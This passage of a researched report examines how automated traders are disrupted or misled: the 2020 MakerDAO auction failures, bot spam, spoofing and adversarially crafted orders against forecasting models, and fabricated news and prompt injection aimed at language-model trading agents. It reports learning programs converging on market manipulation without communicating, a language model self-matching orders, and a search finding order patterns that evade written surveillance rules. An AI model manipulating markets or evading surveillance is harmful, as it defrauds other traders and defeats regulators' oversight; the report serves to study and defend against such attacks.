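Congestion can also shorten the delay, which weakens the protection. Someone has to send a transaction to update the feed, and the module accepts one update in each clock hour. Suppose congestion blocks the 1:00 update until 1:50, and that update reads in a false price. The next update can happen at 2:00, so the false price can take effect after 10 minutes instead of 60. According to MakerDAO's documentation, the designers accepted this weakness so that MKR holders would know when to check for attacks. *OSM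 (Oracle Security Module)*, in the developer documentation of MakerDAO's successor, Sky, still describes a delayed feed.

### Evidence of a deliberate flood

Blocknative claims that the liquidations were "an engineered event". From exactly 09:00 UTC on March 12, the company recorded a rapid rise in transactions that never entered a block. The rate doubled after about 35 minutes. Most of these transactions offered a gas price of 5 gwei when the market required about 30 or more.

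Many of the transactions were replacements for earlier ones from the same address. In one case, Blocknative counted 418 versions of a single transaction in under an hour, one every 6.86 seconds on average. It found more than 20 addresses doing this within one minute.

Ethereum's software normally prevents such floods by requiring a replacement transaction to offer at least 10% more than the original. According to Blocknative, the senders got around this rule by sending a slightly altered version at the same price or less, either after nodes had dropped the original or when they were expected to. Nodes that had dropped the original accepted the new version, and the alteration got it past the spam filters. Ethereum charges only for transactions that enter a block, so the flood cost very little. It would have taken up space in the pools and distorted the fees that programs calculated from pending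 transactions.

This is good evidence that some programs were flooding the network, but much weaker evidence that they did so to win the auctions. Blocknative doesn't connect any of the flooding addresses with a zero bidder. The flood started seven hours before auction 1866, when its sender could only have guessed that thousands of auctions would follow. The transaction with 418 replacements entered a block after its sender raised the fee, so the sender wanted it to go through at some point.

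Events on March 13 also count against the claim that the flood caused the auctions to fail. Blocknative reports that on March 12 the gas prices of successful and unsuccessful transactions split into two groups, which it treats as a sign of manipulation. On March 13 gas prices rose similarly without this split, yet bids of zero still won many auctions in the early morning.

Blocknative calls its conclusions "in-process findings" and says that more data might undermine them. The company also sells the monitoring it recommends as protection, but it published a sample of its data so others could check the analysis. Kjäer repeats the explanation as a possibility but did not examine the mempool data, so the thesis isn't independent confirmation. MakerDAO said in April 2020 that there was too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack, although it had its own interest in how people explained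 the losses.

### Other sources of congestion

Panic explains much of the traffic, with no need to assume that anyone congested the network on purpose. Ether owners were trying to sell, borrowers were trying to save their vaults from liquidation, and trading programs were reacting to both. All of them had reason to offer higher transaction fees.

Arbitrage bots, which try to profit from price differences between markets, may explain the replacements. In *backrunning*, a bot tries to place its transaction directly after someone else's to profit from the price change that the earlier one causes. The Block's *'Backrunning' bots are driving up Ethereum transaction costs* (2020) attributed high fees that August to such bots and reported that they were exploiting a quirk in the most popular Ethereum software. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that some bots flooded the chain with zero-value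 transactions to crowd out rivals, and that such spam had increased since the March crash.

Blocknative acknowledges that the replacements might be related to backrunning. They don't fully match the activity in ForkLog's report, though, because the bots there filled blocks and paid fees, while most of the transactions in Blocknative's data offered fees too low to be included in a block.

The keepers' design worsened the effects of congestion on them. Many keepers didn't check whether a bid had entered a block before sending the next one, and MakerDAO's own keeper had no proper strategy for setting its gas price until its developers added one on March 13. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) attributes that month's unusual results to both congestion and faulty keepers.

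### Who profited

The programs that bid zero profited from the congestion without having to cause it. They only needed to offer a high enough gas price to get their bids recorded while their rivals weren't bidding. A bid of zero also put no Dai at risk, so a program could try it in every auction. Glassnode describes one such bidder, probably a bot, followed by several copycats. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* reports that profits from all MakerDAO liquidations reached $13.13 million in March 2020.

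The auctions had very little competition even apart from the network congestion. MakerDAO says about four keepers were active. One belonged to the foundation that developed the system and couldn't bid properly for several hours because of technical problems. Two were submitting zero bids. The fourth ran out of Dai and stopped bidding for several hours. Dai had become so scarce that it traded as high as $1.126.

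Keepers with no Dai could not have bid even if the mempool had been empty. Congestion blocked at least one serious bidder, in auction 1866, but nobody has established how many of the 1,462 auctions would have had a different winner on a clear network. The most likely explanation is that ordinary congestion, a shortage of Dai and badly designed keepers removed most of the competition, and a few bidders took advantage. The flood may have contributed, but the evidence doesn't show that those bidders caused it.

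### A longer window and a new type of auction

On March 13 MKR holders voted to extend the bid window from 10 minutes to 6 hours. CoinDesk reports that angry users had asked why the window had been cut from 3 days to 10 minutes. MakerDAO also raised the largest lot from 50 to 500 ether, so fewer auctions were needed for the same amount of collateral.

The longer window gave a keeper time to notice and fix a blocked bid, but it also locked up the leading bidder's Dai for longer. This worsened the shortage of money for bidding when many auctions ran at once. Bidders also faced more risk from price changes. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* found that in the liquidations where bidders lost money, the collateral's price had moved during the auction.

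In August 2020 MakerDAO capped the total debt under auction at 20 million Dai. Any new liquidation that would exceed the cap had to wait. This protected keepers from a sudden wave of auctions, but the collateral behind an unsafe loan could lose more value during the wait. By mid-November the total had never exceeded 391,928 Dai, so the cap had not yet affected any auction.

All 356 auctions from March 17 to November 17 covered their debts, but they were a mild test of the longer window. When ether fell by more than 30% in early September, only 0.76 million Dai of debt was liquidated, about 4% of the amount on March 12 and 13. Borrowers had also become much better at rescuing their vaults in time.

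In 2021 MakerDAO replaced the auctions with Liquidations 2.0, in which the price started high and fell until a buyer accepted it. ChainSecurity, a firm that audited the new programs, explains that buyers could complete a purchase within a single block and no longer needed their own capital, because they could use a *flash loan*, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender loses nothing.

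*StableSims* (2022), a simulation study of the new design, explains how it prevents uncontested bids of zero. The system sets the starting price from its price feed, and the price then falls until a bid gets through or it drops so far that someone has to restart the auction. Under the old rules, a bidder could win with a bid of zero if no rival's bid got through. Congestion can still give a buyer a limited discount. The new design also depends more heavily on the price feed, because a feed that is far too low could start the auction at a bargain price. Kjäer wrote in August 2021 that almost all auctions under the new system had covered their debts, but that the system had not yet faced a comparable crash.

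### Automated spam on faster blockchains

Much of Ethereum's trading has moved to faster and cheaper networks, called layer 2s, that process transactions themselves and record only summaries on Ethereum. Bots flood these networks as well, mainly looking for arbitrage. On several of them, outsiders can't see pending transactions, so bots can't tell in advance when an opportunity will arise. They therefore send a stream of transactions, each of which compares prices when it runs and trades only if there is a profit.

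*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* measured this activity on three networks. "Gas" here means computing capacity, and the last column counts only transactions in which an arbitrage bot contacted an exchange:

| Network | Share of gas used by arbitrage bots, early 2025 | Bot transactions that ended in a trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 51% | 6.3% |
| Optimism | 55% | 12% |
| Arbitrum | 7% | 52.6% |

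On Ethereum itself, where bots usually find an opportunity before they send anything, 95.8% of such transactions ended in a trade. The bots on the faster networks paid less than a quarter of all fees.

Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* examined one bot on Base that made about 350 failed attempts for each success. One successful attempt earned $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees. Two operators were responsible for more than 80% of the spam on Base. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the network nearly doubled its capacity, and spam took up almost all the increase. Flashbots, which designs systems for auctioning a place in a block, presents such auctions as the solution.

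Estimates of total spam vary with how spam is defined. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that spam used about a quarter of gas on both Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. That is much less than the other study's figure for Base and much more than its figure for Arbitrum.

These bots fill blocks and raise fees, though not in order to delay anyone. This leaves less spare capacity for an urgent bid or loan repayment when a crash also brings panic traffic. The studies measured capacity use and fees but not whether deadlines were missed, so they don't show how often the bots cause missed deadlines.

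Low fees are a large part of the cause of spam. *Timing Games* models the number of spam transactions as roughly V/c, where V is the expected value of an opportunity and c is the cost of one transaction. An opportunity worth $1 attracts about 100 transactions at one cent each, and about 1,000 at a tenth of a cent. A minimum fee should therefore reduce spam.

Base has tried to reduce spam both by cutting capacity and by raising fees. In June 2025 it cut its target for gas per block from 70 million to 50 million. Over the next 30 days spam fell by 34%, but other activity fell by 24%. In December 2025 Base introduced a minimum gas price, which it then raised in steps. Category Labs found that spam's share of gas dropped from about 26% to below 9% over the following months, while other use stayed stable or grew. *To Wait or To Probe*, a study of arbitrage bots on Base, finds that the amount of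 spam a bot produces depends on how it searches, and examines how minimum fees affect which kinds of bots can survive.

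## Misleading orders aimed at price-prediction models

MakerDAO's keepers lost auctions because their bids arrived late. An automated trader can also lose money when it acts on time, if someone has manipulated its prediction. Many trading programs forecast the next price move from the limit order book, and anyone who can place an order can change the book. Researchers have used misleading orders to cause errors in learned forecasting models on recorded market data, and they have tested controls on such orders in simulated markets. All the trading in these experiments was simulated, so the results don't show how much a real firm would lose.

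### How orders become a forecast

A common input to such a forecast is the *order-book imbalance*. If traders are offering to buy B shares and to sell A shares at prices near the best bid and ask, the imbalance is

I = (B − A) / (B + A).

Order book imbalance runs from −1, when there are only sell orders, to 1, when there are only buy orders. The price tends to rise after a high value, because sellers must work through many buy orders before the price can fall, while a few purchases use up the sell orders.

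Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, measured this relationship for five Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012. For each extra unit of imbalance, Microsoft's price rose over the next second by an average of 0.48 times half the spread. The figure was 0.35 for Intel and at most 0.03 for Apple, Amazon and Google. These figures differ mostly because they are expressed relative to half the spread, and the last three stocks had much wider spreads. In cents, the average rise was between 0.13 and 0.24 for all five stocks.

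Suppose the order book holds 700 shares on each side, so the imbalance is zero. A trader adds an order to buy 600 shares just below the best bid. The imbalance rises to (1,300 − 700)/2,000 = 0.3, and a model fitted to the Microsoft data would predict that the price will rise within a second by about 0.14 times half the spread (0.3 × 0.48). The forecast changes even if nobody trades with the new order, and the trader can cancel it a moment later.

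A provenance check wouldn't catch a misleading order, because the order is genuine and the exchange published it. Nasdaq's feed usually doesn't show who placed an order, and the forecasting program can't determine whether the owner wants to trade. It could wait to see whether the order stays in the book, but by then the predicted price move may be over.

### Spoofing

*Spoofing* means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they trade. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A spoofer who wants to sell shares first places large buy orders at several prices, often within milliseconds. Other traders mistake these for real demand and raise their bids. The spoofer then cancels the false orders and sells at the higher price. Spoofers often place the false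 orders a few price levels away from the best bid, where other traders can see them but the orders are unlikely to be filled.

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, made spoofing illegal. The offence depends on the trader's intent when placing the order, since honest traders also cancel most of their orders.

Spoofing misleads rivals through the content of orders, rather than slowing them down with a large number of messages as quote stuffing does. A handful of orders may be enough, so a limit on messages per second does little to prevent spoofing.

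### Choosing the orders by optimisation

A human spoofer relies on experience to choose misleading orders. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose them, adapting methods that other researchers had developed to fool image classifiers.

The researchers used Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, taking only the first hour of each trading day. For each stock, they trained models on 16 days and tested them on the following four. For every hundredth of a second, they averaged the ten best prices on each side of the order book, weighted by the number of shares at each price. A model received one minute of these averages, 6,000 in all, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

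The three kinds of model were a linear classifier, a *multilayer perceptron* (a plain neural network, here with four large layers) and an *LSTM* (a network that reads a series one step at a time). They were only slightly more accurate than guessing. The three outcomes were about equally common, so a guess would be right 33.3% of the time, and the models were right 34.2% to 37.1% of the time. Even profitable forecasting models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

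The attacker could add orders for whole shares at the ten best buying and selling prices, worth at most $100,000 in total. The program calculated which extra orders would increase the model's error fastest and added them. It repeated this up to 200 times, until the model made a wrong prediction or the budget ran out. For comparison, Goldblum and colleagues also placed orders at random, with a budget of over $2 million.

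| Stock and model | Accuracy without attack | Change with random orders (points) | Change with crafted orders (points) | Average value of crafted orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford, perceptron | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, perceptron | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
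| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

The crafted orders for Ford made up 0.4% or less of the shares in the order book, yet they reduced the perceptron's accuracy to about 7%. General Electric's results were similar. Nvidia was harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and it had a fifth of the trading volume, so the attacker could adjust the average only in coarse steps.

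Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to random noise but not to cleverly placed orders. This overstates the perceptron's robustness to noise. Its advantage over guessing on Ford was about three percentage points, and the random orders eliminated it. A rival who only wanted to make a competitor's forecasts worthless would therefore not have needed an optimisation program, although $2 million of random orders is an expensive way to do it.

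### One pattern for many minutes and models

The attacks in the table couldn't work in a real market. The attacker knew which way the price would go, saw the whole minute before placing the first order, and had a copy of the victim's model.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore computed fixed patterns of orders. Each pattern specified how many shares to place, when, and how far from the best price, to produce one chosen prediction, such as a fall. They built a pattern from many past one-minute samples, then applied it unchanged to samples from later days and to models it wasn't built for. A prepared pattern also saves time because the attacker has nothing to calculate during the minute.

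A pattern built using the perceptron for Ford, with orders equal to 0.8% of the shares in the book, switched 36% of that model's predictions to the one the attacker chose, along with 40% of the LSTM's and 12% of the linear model's. A pattern built using the linear model fooled the perceptron 24% of the time and the LSTM 31%, but the linear model itself only 9.5%. The LSTM had looked like the most robust neural network in the earlier test, probably only because it hid the information that the optimisation program needed to choose its next orders.

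The fooling rates count only predictions that were correct before the attack and that differed from the attacker's target. The LSTM was right about 36% of the time, so a 40% fooling rate amounts to less than 15% of all its predictions. Goldblum and colleagues don't report how often random patterns would have done the same. A fixed pattern did carry over to new days and other models, but the test days came from the same month as the training days, so how long it would keep working is unknown.

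A person could make some sense of the patterns. To make the model predict a fall, the attacker placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Buy orders have lower prices and pull the weighted average down, while sell orders pull it up, so the sequence created a dip. The model seems to have learned that such swings tend to reverse.

### Other traders' reactions and the risk of a trade

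The tests replayed market data recorded in 2019, so other traders' orders stayed the same whatever the attacker did. The victim only made predictions and had no rules for turning them into trades, so the experiment measured neither its losses nor the attacker's profit. The models predicted a weighted average price at which nobody can trade, and the attacker's own orders counted toward that average.

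Goldblum and colleagues estimated that the attack cost less than a dollar on average, before fees. Few of the attacker's orders traded, and the price afterwards rose about as often as it fell. A single attempt is riskier than this average suggests, because a spoofer with $24,000 of buy orders in the book could end up owning all of the shares if the price suddenly dropped.

Nandi and colleagues tested misleading orders in ABIDES, a market simulator in which 1,116 trading programs respond to one another. Once a minute, a test program placed orders on one side of the order book, recorded the price and then cancelled the orders. When the orders equalled the quantity normally available at the best price and were placed one price step behind it, the market price moved by 9% of half the spread within a second. Displaying six times that quantity had no greater effect. When the orders were placed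 five steps behind the best price, the effect after a second was too small to distinguish from zero.

Misleading orders may have to sit close to the best price to work quickly, which is also where other traders are most likely to accept them. In the simulator, misleading orders near the best price traded regularly, while those further back rarely did. Much of the price movement may have come from these orders absorbing other traders' sales or purchases, rather than from programs making wrong predictions based on the order book. If real markets work the same way, replaying old data underestimates the risk to the spoofer.

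### Programs that learn to manipulate

In these experiments, people designed the attacker to mislead. A trading program might also learn to manipulate the market by itself if its developers reward it for profit and the market allows it. Developers usually train such programs with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested how much experience a trading program needs to learn manipulation. The simulated market has no order book, and the program moves the price with real purchases and sales, so this isn't spoofing. The program trades 21 times and has to finish with no shares. A trade 20 times as large has only about 1.35 times the lasting effect on the price, so twenty small purchases raise the price far more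 than one sale of the whole holding lowers it. But a large sale also gets a worse price, so the scheme is profitable only if the amounts traded are small.

After 500 practice rounds, the program had learned to buy 20 times and then sell everything. The design strongly encouraged this, because the reward for each step favoured buying and the rules forced a sale at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward, the program learned to sell first.

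They compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct formula for price movements but had to estimate its parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated trading sequences. Volatility decided which did better:

- At the lowest volatility, both made a profit on average if the conventional method had 5,000 sequences, and the conventional method earned more.
- At the middle level, the learning program made a small but statistically significant profit. The conventional method lost heavily with 500 sequences and earned almost nothing with 5,000.
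- At the highest level, no method made a profit that stood out from chance in 1,000 test runs, even with full knowledge of the market's rules.

Tsaknaki and colleagues have shown that a program can learn this kind of manipulation from little data in a calm simulated market. But at the highest level of volatility, the only one taken from real share prices, random noise in the price drowned out the gains.

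Research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School examines several learning programs at once. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations in which speculators receive information about an asset's value and trade on it. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026), an article on the research, calls the speculators' victims positive-feedback investors. These investors follow trends, buying after the price has risen and selling after it has fallen.

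When the asset's value rises, the speculators buy together and push the price above the new value. The trend followers join in, and the speculators sell as the price comes back down. Simpler learning programs, which only react to past results, didn't do this. The speculators needed a planning component to anticipate how a trade now would affect later prices.

Such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each speculator has a reason to break the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others can hardly punish one who deviates. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that when trend following was strong, the programs nevertheless converged, without communicating, on rules triggered by price movements.

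Goldstein argues that such results carry over to real markets more easily than results from experiments with people, because programs, unlike people, don't respond to being in a laboratory. That may be true, but a real market has other traders, costs and rules that the simulation leaves out. His legal point is stronger. Regulators usually look for communication or intent before they act against collusion, and these programs coordinated without either.

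### Gates before the market and surveillance after it

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose several layers of control for AI in finance, from modules beside each model that act within milliseconds to monitoring by regulators. Nandi and colleagues built their simulator, TradeGauntlet, to test two types of control on trading programs. A *pre-trade gate* checks an order before it reaches the market and can reject it. *Surveillance* searches the record afterwards and raises an alert about any suspicious pattern.

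The simpler of the two gates checked each order on its own. It rejected very large orders, orders that would spread an account over more than two price levels on one side, and orders that would trade against the account's own orders. Many small orders could still add up to a large misleading total, so the *aggregate gate* also capped the total quantity an account could have waiting on each side at twice the amount normally available at the best price. Both gates could stop an account from placing new orders if it had been cancelling nearly all its orders.

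The first test ran two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated sessions. The models had legitimate tasks, either buying a set quantity cheaply or acting as a market maker. They made one decision a minute, which is very slow for a trading program. Neither model showed the spoofing patterns defined in the surveillance rules. Every alert came from a *self-match*, in which a model's new order traded with one of its own earlier orders. As a market maker with no gate, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, compared with 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

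The gates eliminated the self-matches, but the aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's completed trades (quantities it both bought and sold) by about 15%. The new cap on totals caused little of this loss. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels and only 9 broke the cap. The conduct reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate without a detectable loss of trades. Haiku made fewer trades with the reminder and showed no detectable benefit, since it rarely matched its own orders even without it.

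The drop to zero alerts doesn't show that the models behaved any better. Surveillance can't find any self-matches if a gate rejects them all. The cap also prevents alerts, because it stops an account at twice the normal quantity, while the matching surveillance rule raises an alert only at three times that quantity.

### What surveillance missed

Nandi and colleagues then replaced the language models with a program that searched for ways to profit from misleading orders without triggering an alert. They ran 24 searches under different gates and market assumptions, and tested the best result of each on 100 new simulated price paths. The written surveillance rules flagged none of these 2,400 episodes. The program had found arrangements of orders that fell just outside the rules' definitions.

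Two other detectors did better. One used the ratio of orders to trades. The other was a small statistical model that learned from examples of misleading and legitimate trading:

| Detector | Misleading episodes flagged (of 2,400) | Large market maker's sessions flagged (of 100) | Other legitimate sessions flagged (of 400) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of orders to trades | 1,816 | 22 | 1 |
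| Learned detector | 2,400 | 15 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 | 23 | 1 |

The learned detector caught all the manipulation, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a legitimate market maker that often replaced its quotes. It might miss other styles of manipulation, because it was trained on the same family of strategies it was tested on, and it relied most on a trait that all those strategies shared and the legitimate programs lacked.

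The written rules also worked better when prices moved realistically. On recorded price paths from 2012, strategies that the program had found on calm simulated paths without a gate set off alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. Strategies from a new search on recorded paths set off alerts in only three or four, but in one market setting avoiding alerts reduced the gain by about 70%. Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to take over the search, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They tried only one model and one prompt, and someone could still use an ordinary search program.

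Lin and Yang had a similar problem with false alerts. They added artificial spoofing to a day of real Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. Their best detector found 95% of the spoofing, but only 40% of its alerts were correct. If spoofing is rarer in practice than in their test data, a smaller share of alerts would be correct.

### How much a cap prevents

TradeGauntlet measures manipulation by how much better a strategy does when the market reacts to displayed orders than when it doesn't. The aggregate cap removed roughly 37% to 44% of the best such gain the searches found. When only orders near the best price could move the market, as the ABIDES results suggest, the cap removed 0% to 24%. The strategies in the main set of searches lost money overall because they paid the spread each time they traded. The market's reaction only reduced those losses, so a real spoofer would need a larger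 effect or another source of profit.

A cap half as large removed about 59% to 67% of the gain, but it shut two large market-making programs out of the market almost completely. A program trying to buy a fixed quantity on a schedule completed 20 percentage points less of its order. Even the looser cap reduced one patient market maker's volume by 31%, though it didn't detectably reduce its profit. None of these figures includes the time a gate needs to check each order, because TradeGauntlet doesn't simulate latency. For firms that compete over nanoseconds, that delay could matter more than the rejected orders.

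## False headlines and automated traders

Some trading programs act on news as well as on prices and orders, so anyone who can publish text can try to mislead them. In April 2013, a false headline reduced the value of US shares by an estimated $136 billion within minutes. False reports also moved markets in April 2025 and March 2026, but those seem to have been mistakes. Researchers have tested how easily fabricated news changes the decisions of trading agents built on language models. Those tests used recorded prices and simulated trades, so only the three false reports show effects on real markets.

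### The Associated Press tweet of 2013

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. They got in after repeated attempts to trick AP reporters into revealing their account details, according to ASIS International's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013). Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, identify the hackers as the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government.

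The S&P 500 share index stood at about 1,578 when the tweet appeared and lost $136 billion in value in about two minutes (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013, *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*). Wang and Saxena say the fall took three minutes. The index dropped to 1,563.03 (Newsday, 2013), a loss of just under 1%. AP and the White House quickly denied the story and prices recovered. The index ended the day up 1.04% (IBTimes UK, *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*).

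The hackers clearly attacked the news agency, whether or not they meant to move share prices. The part algorithms played is less clear. South China Morning Post's *False tweet that Obama was injured raises social media doubts* contrasts computers that reacted to the tweet with a floor trader who phoned a client two blocks from the White House. Gandel (2013) recalls that less than a year earlier the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a very similar event, in which hackers would plant a false story and Twitter bots would spread it until the market crashed. But none of these accounts identifies a program that read the tweet and sold.

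The timing doesn't settle the question either. On the charts in Brown's blog post *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, selling began about two minutes after the tweet, and prices were back to their earlier level within six. That is long enough for people to read a tweet and sell, and programs that follow prices could then have sold too without reading anything. The published accounts also don't specify whether the programs involved used fixed rules or learned models.

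### False reports in 2025 and 2026

On the morning of April 7, 2025, US shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. At around 10:10 a.m., a headline began to spread on X claiming that Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. According to Michigan Public (2025), the headline was then repeated by an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. Analysts on CNBC began discussing it, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The White House then denied the claim.

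The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain, according to *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025). Michigan Public reports a swing of $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, while *How a game of broken telephone added then subtracted $4 trillion* (Moreno) reports about $4 trillion, possibly over a different period. The ten-minute window starts slightly before the headline reportedly appeared, so either the times are approximate or part of the rise had another cause.

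This seems to have been an error. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) calls the origin unclear but says that someone had apparently misinterpreted Hassett's comments. Jones (2025) traces the rumour to Hassett's interview with Fox News. Moreno cites a different account, that it began with an alert from Benzinga, a financial news service. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading, but doesn't say which programs read them.

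In the 2026 case, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's X account posted on March 10, during the war with Iran, that the US Navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries nearly a fifth of the world's oil. The main US crude price fell by as much as 19%, and a fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million in market value in ten minutes, according to *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026). Oil prices had already swung sharply that week, so the post may not have caused the whole fall.

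AFP's *White House says US Navy has not escorted tanker through Strait* (2026) reports that Wright's account deleted the post within minutes, the White House said no escort had taken place, and prices partly recovered. The Energy Department blamed staff for putting the wrong caption on a video. Truthout (2026) reports that critics accused Wright of manipulating the market. Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026) reports that he called the post a "miscommunication" and took responsibility for it. The published evidence supports an error more than an attack.

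### The cost of checking first

In all three cases, many traders would have avoided a loss by waiting a few minutes. But traders who always wait give up most of the profit from true news, because the price moves as soon as others act on it. Wang and Saxena argue that the advantage from having news early disappears within seconds to minutes, though they didn't measure how fast.

A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose that acting immediately on a true headline earns g, acting on a false one loses L, and a share p of headlines is false. A perfect check takes long enough that only a fraction r of the profit remains. Acting immediately earns (1 − p)g − pL on average, and checking first earns (1 − p)rg. Checking is therefore better when

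pL > (1 − p)(1 − r)g.

The table assumes that a true headline is worth $100 at first and that its value halves every 30 seconds:

| Time needed to check | Loss on a false headline | Checking pays if the share of false headlines exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | $100 | 6.3% |
| 60 seconds | $100 | 43% |
| 3 seconds | $1,000 | 0.7% |
| 60 seconds | $1,000 | 7.0% |

If false headlines are rare, a trader whose checks are slow will usually do better by trading immediately, and an attacker can exploit this. Checking makes more sense for the few headlines that would trigger a very large trade, because a mistake there costs much more. Faster checks also help a lot.

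### An attacker who can only post text

Language models make it easy to build a trading agent that reads ordinary prose. Wang and Saxena note that the stockbroker Robinhood now lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and that two other brokers have introduced similar services. The researchers tested how an attacker could mislead such an agent just by posting text where its news feed would pick it up. Their attacker doesn't know the agent's instructions or which model it uses, and can't take over a major news outlet. The study doesn't cover attacks through the order book, such as spoofing.

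The main agent made a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model received prices, technical indicators and news for one share, and returned buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena chose a single call to a fast, cheap model because agents that make many calls can take minutes to decide. But their agent used daily prices and had no deadline, so the results show how easily false news steers an agent designed for speed, without testing it under time pressure.

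The study covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares. It mainly compared fabricated information (3,750 runs) with *prompt injection* (3,000 runs), which is text that tries to override the agent's instructions. An attack succeeded if it changed the action or the number of shares the agent would otherwise have chosen. When Wang and Saxena repeated the decisions 150 times without added text, none changed.

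| Text added to the agent's input | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| A false fact, such as a chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| A false panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A misleading selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claim that investors' mood has changed | 50.7% |
| **All fabricated information** | **61.7%** |
| **Prompt injection** | **13.8%** |

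Prompt injection conflicts with the agent's task, whereas false news looks like the kind of information the agent is supposed to act on. The gap in success rates is slightly smaller than it looks, because one type of prompt injection targeted tools this agent didn't have. Without that type, the success rate for prompt injection is 16.2%.

Two headlines of about 30 words changed the decision on all 15 shares in every run. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other reported that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. In a test on three shares, adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed didn't weaken the effect.

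The attacker could usually choose how the decision changed too, which this report calls steering, as distinct from a general loss of accuracy. In a separate set of 990 runs, based on 22 kinds of event, 543 decisions changed, and 87% of those changed to the action the attacker wanted. In most of the others, the attacker wanted a sale but the agent only cancelled a planned purchase.

False indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the real indicators already supported buying. The success rate also varied by company, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. An attacker who can choose the share and the moment would therefore succeed more often than average.

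The 62% figure could be too high or too low. Wang and Saxena didn't add harmless blocks of text for comparison, so some decisions may have changed just because the input was longer. On the other hand, they put the false text under a label that marked it as adversarial, which a real attacker wouldn't do. They then tried the 12 strongest headlines on three shares with and without the label, and moved the unlabelled version to the top of the feed:

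| Model | With label | Without label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled text.

A false report can change an automated trader's decision without causing a loss. In a two-month simulation on six shares, each false report that encouraged buying led the agent to place about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power as the attacker wanted. Because those shares mostly rose, the victim was $1,309 better off on average than without the attack. A campaign of bad news cost the victim $309 on average. A single false report made little difference either way. To profit, an attacker would also need money and a brokerage account to trade against the victim.

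### Why the text alone isn't enough

Wang and Saxena also varied the wording of a few headlines. The original headline about the arrested chief executive succeeded every time. Removing either its source or its signs of urgency, such as "BREAKING" and "this morning", lowered the success rate to 0%, although the headline still reported an arrest. Adding "unconfirmed reports suggest" to headlines reduced success by 60% to 80%.

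They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. This is plausible but rests on very little evidence, since they tested each headline on one share and ran each version five times. Some of the edits also removed information. For example, they treated a trading halt, which is an exchange's pause in trading a share, as a source, but a halt is itself news.

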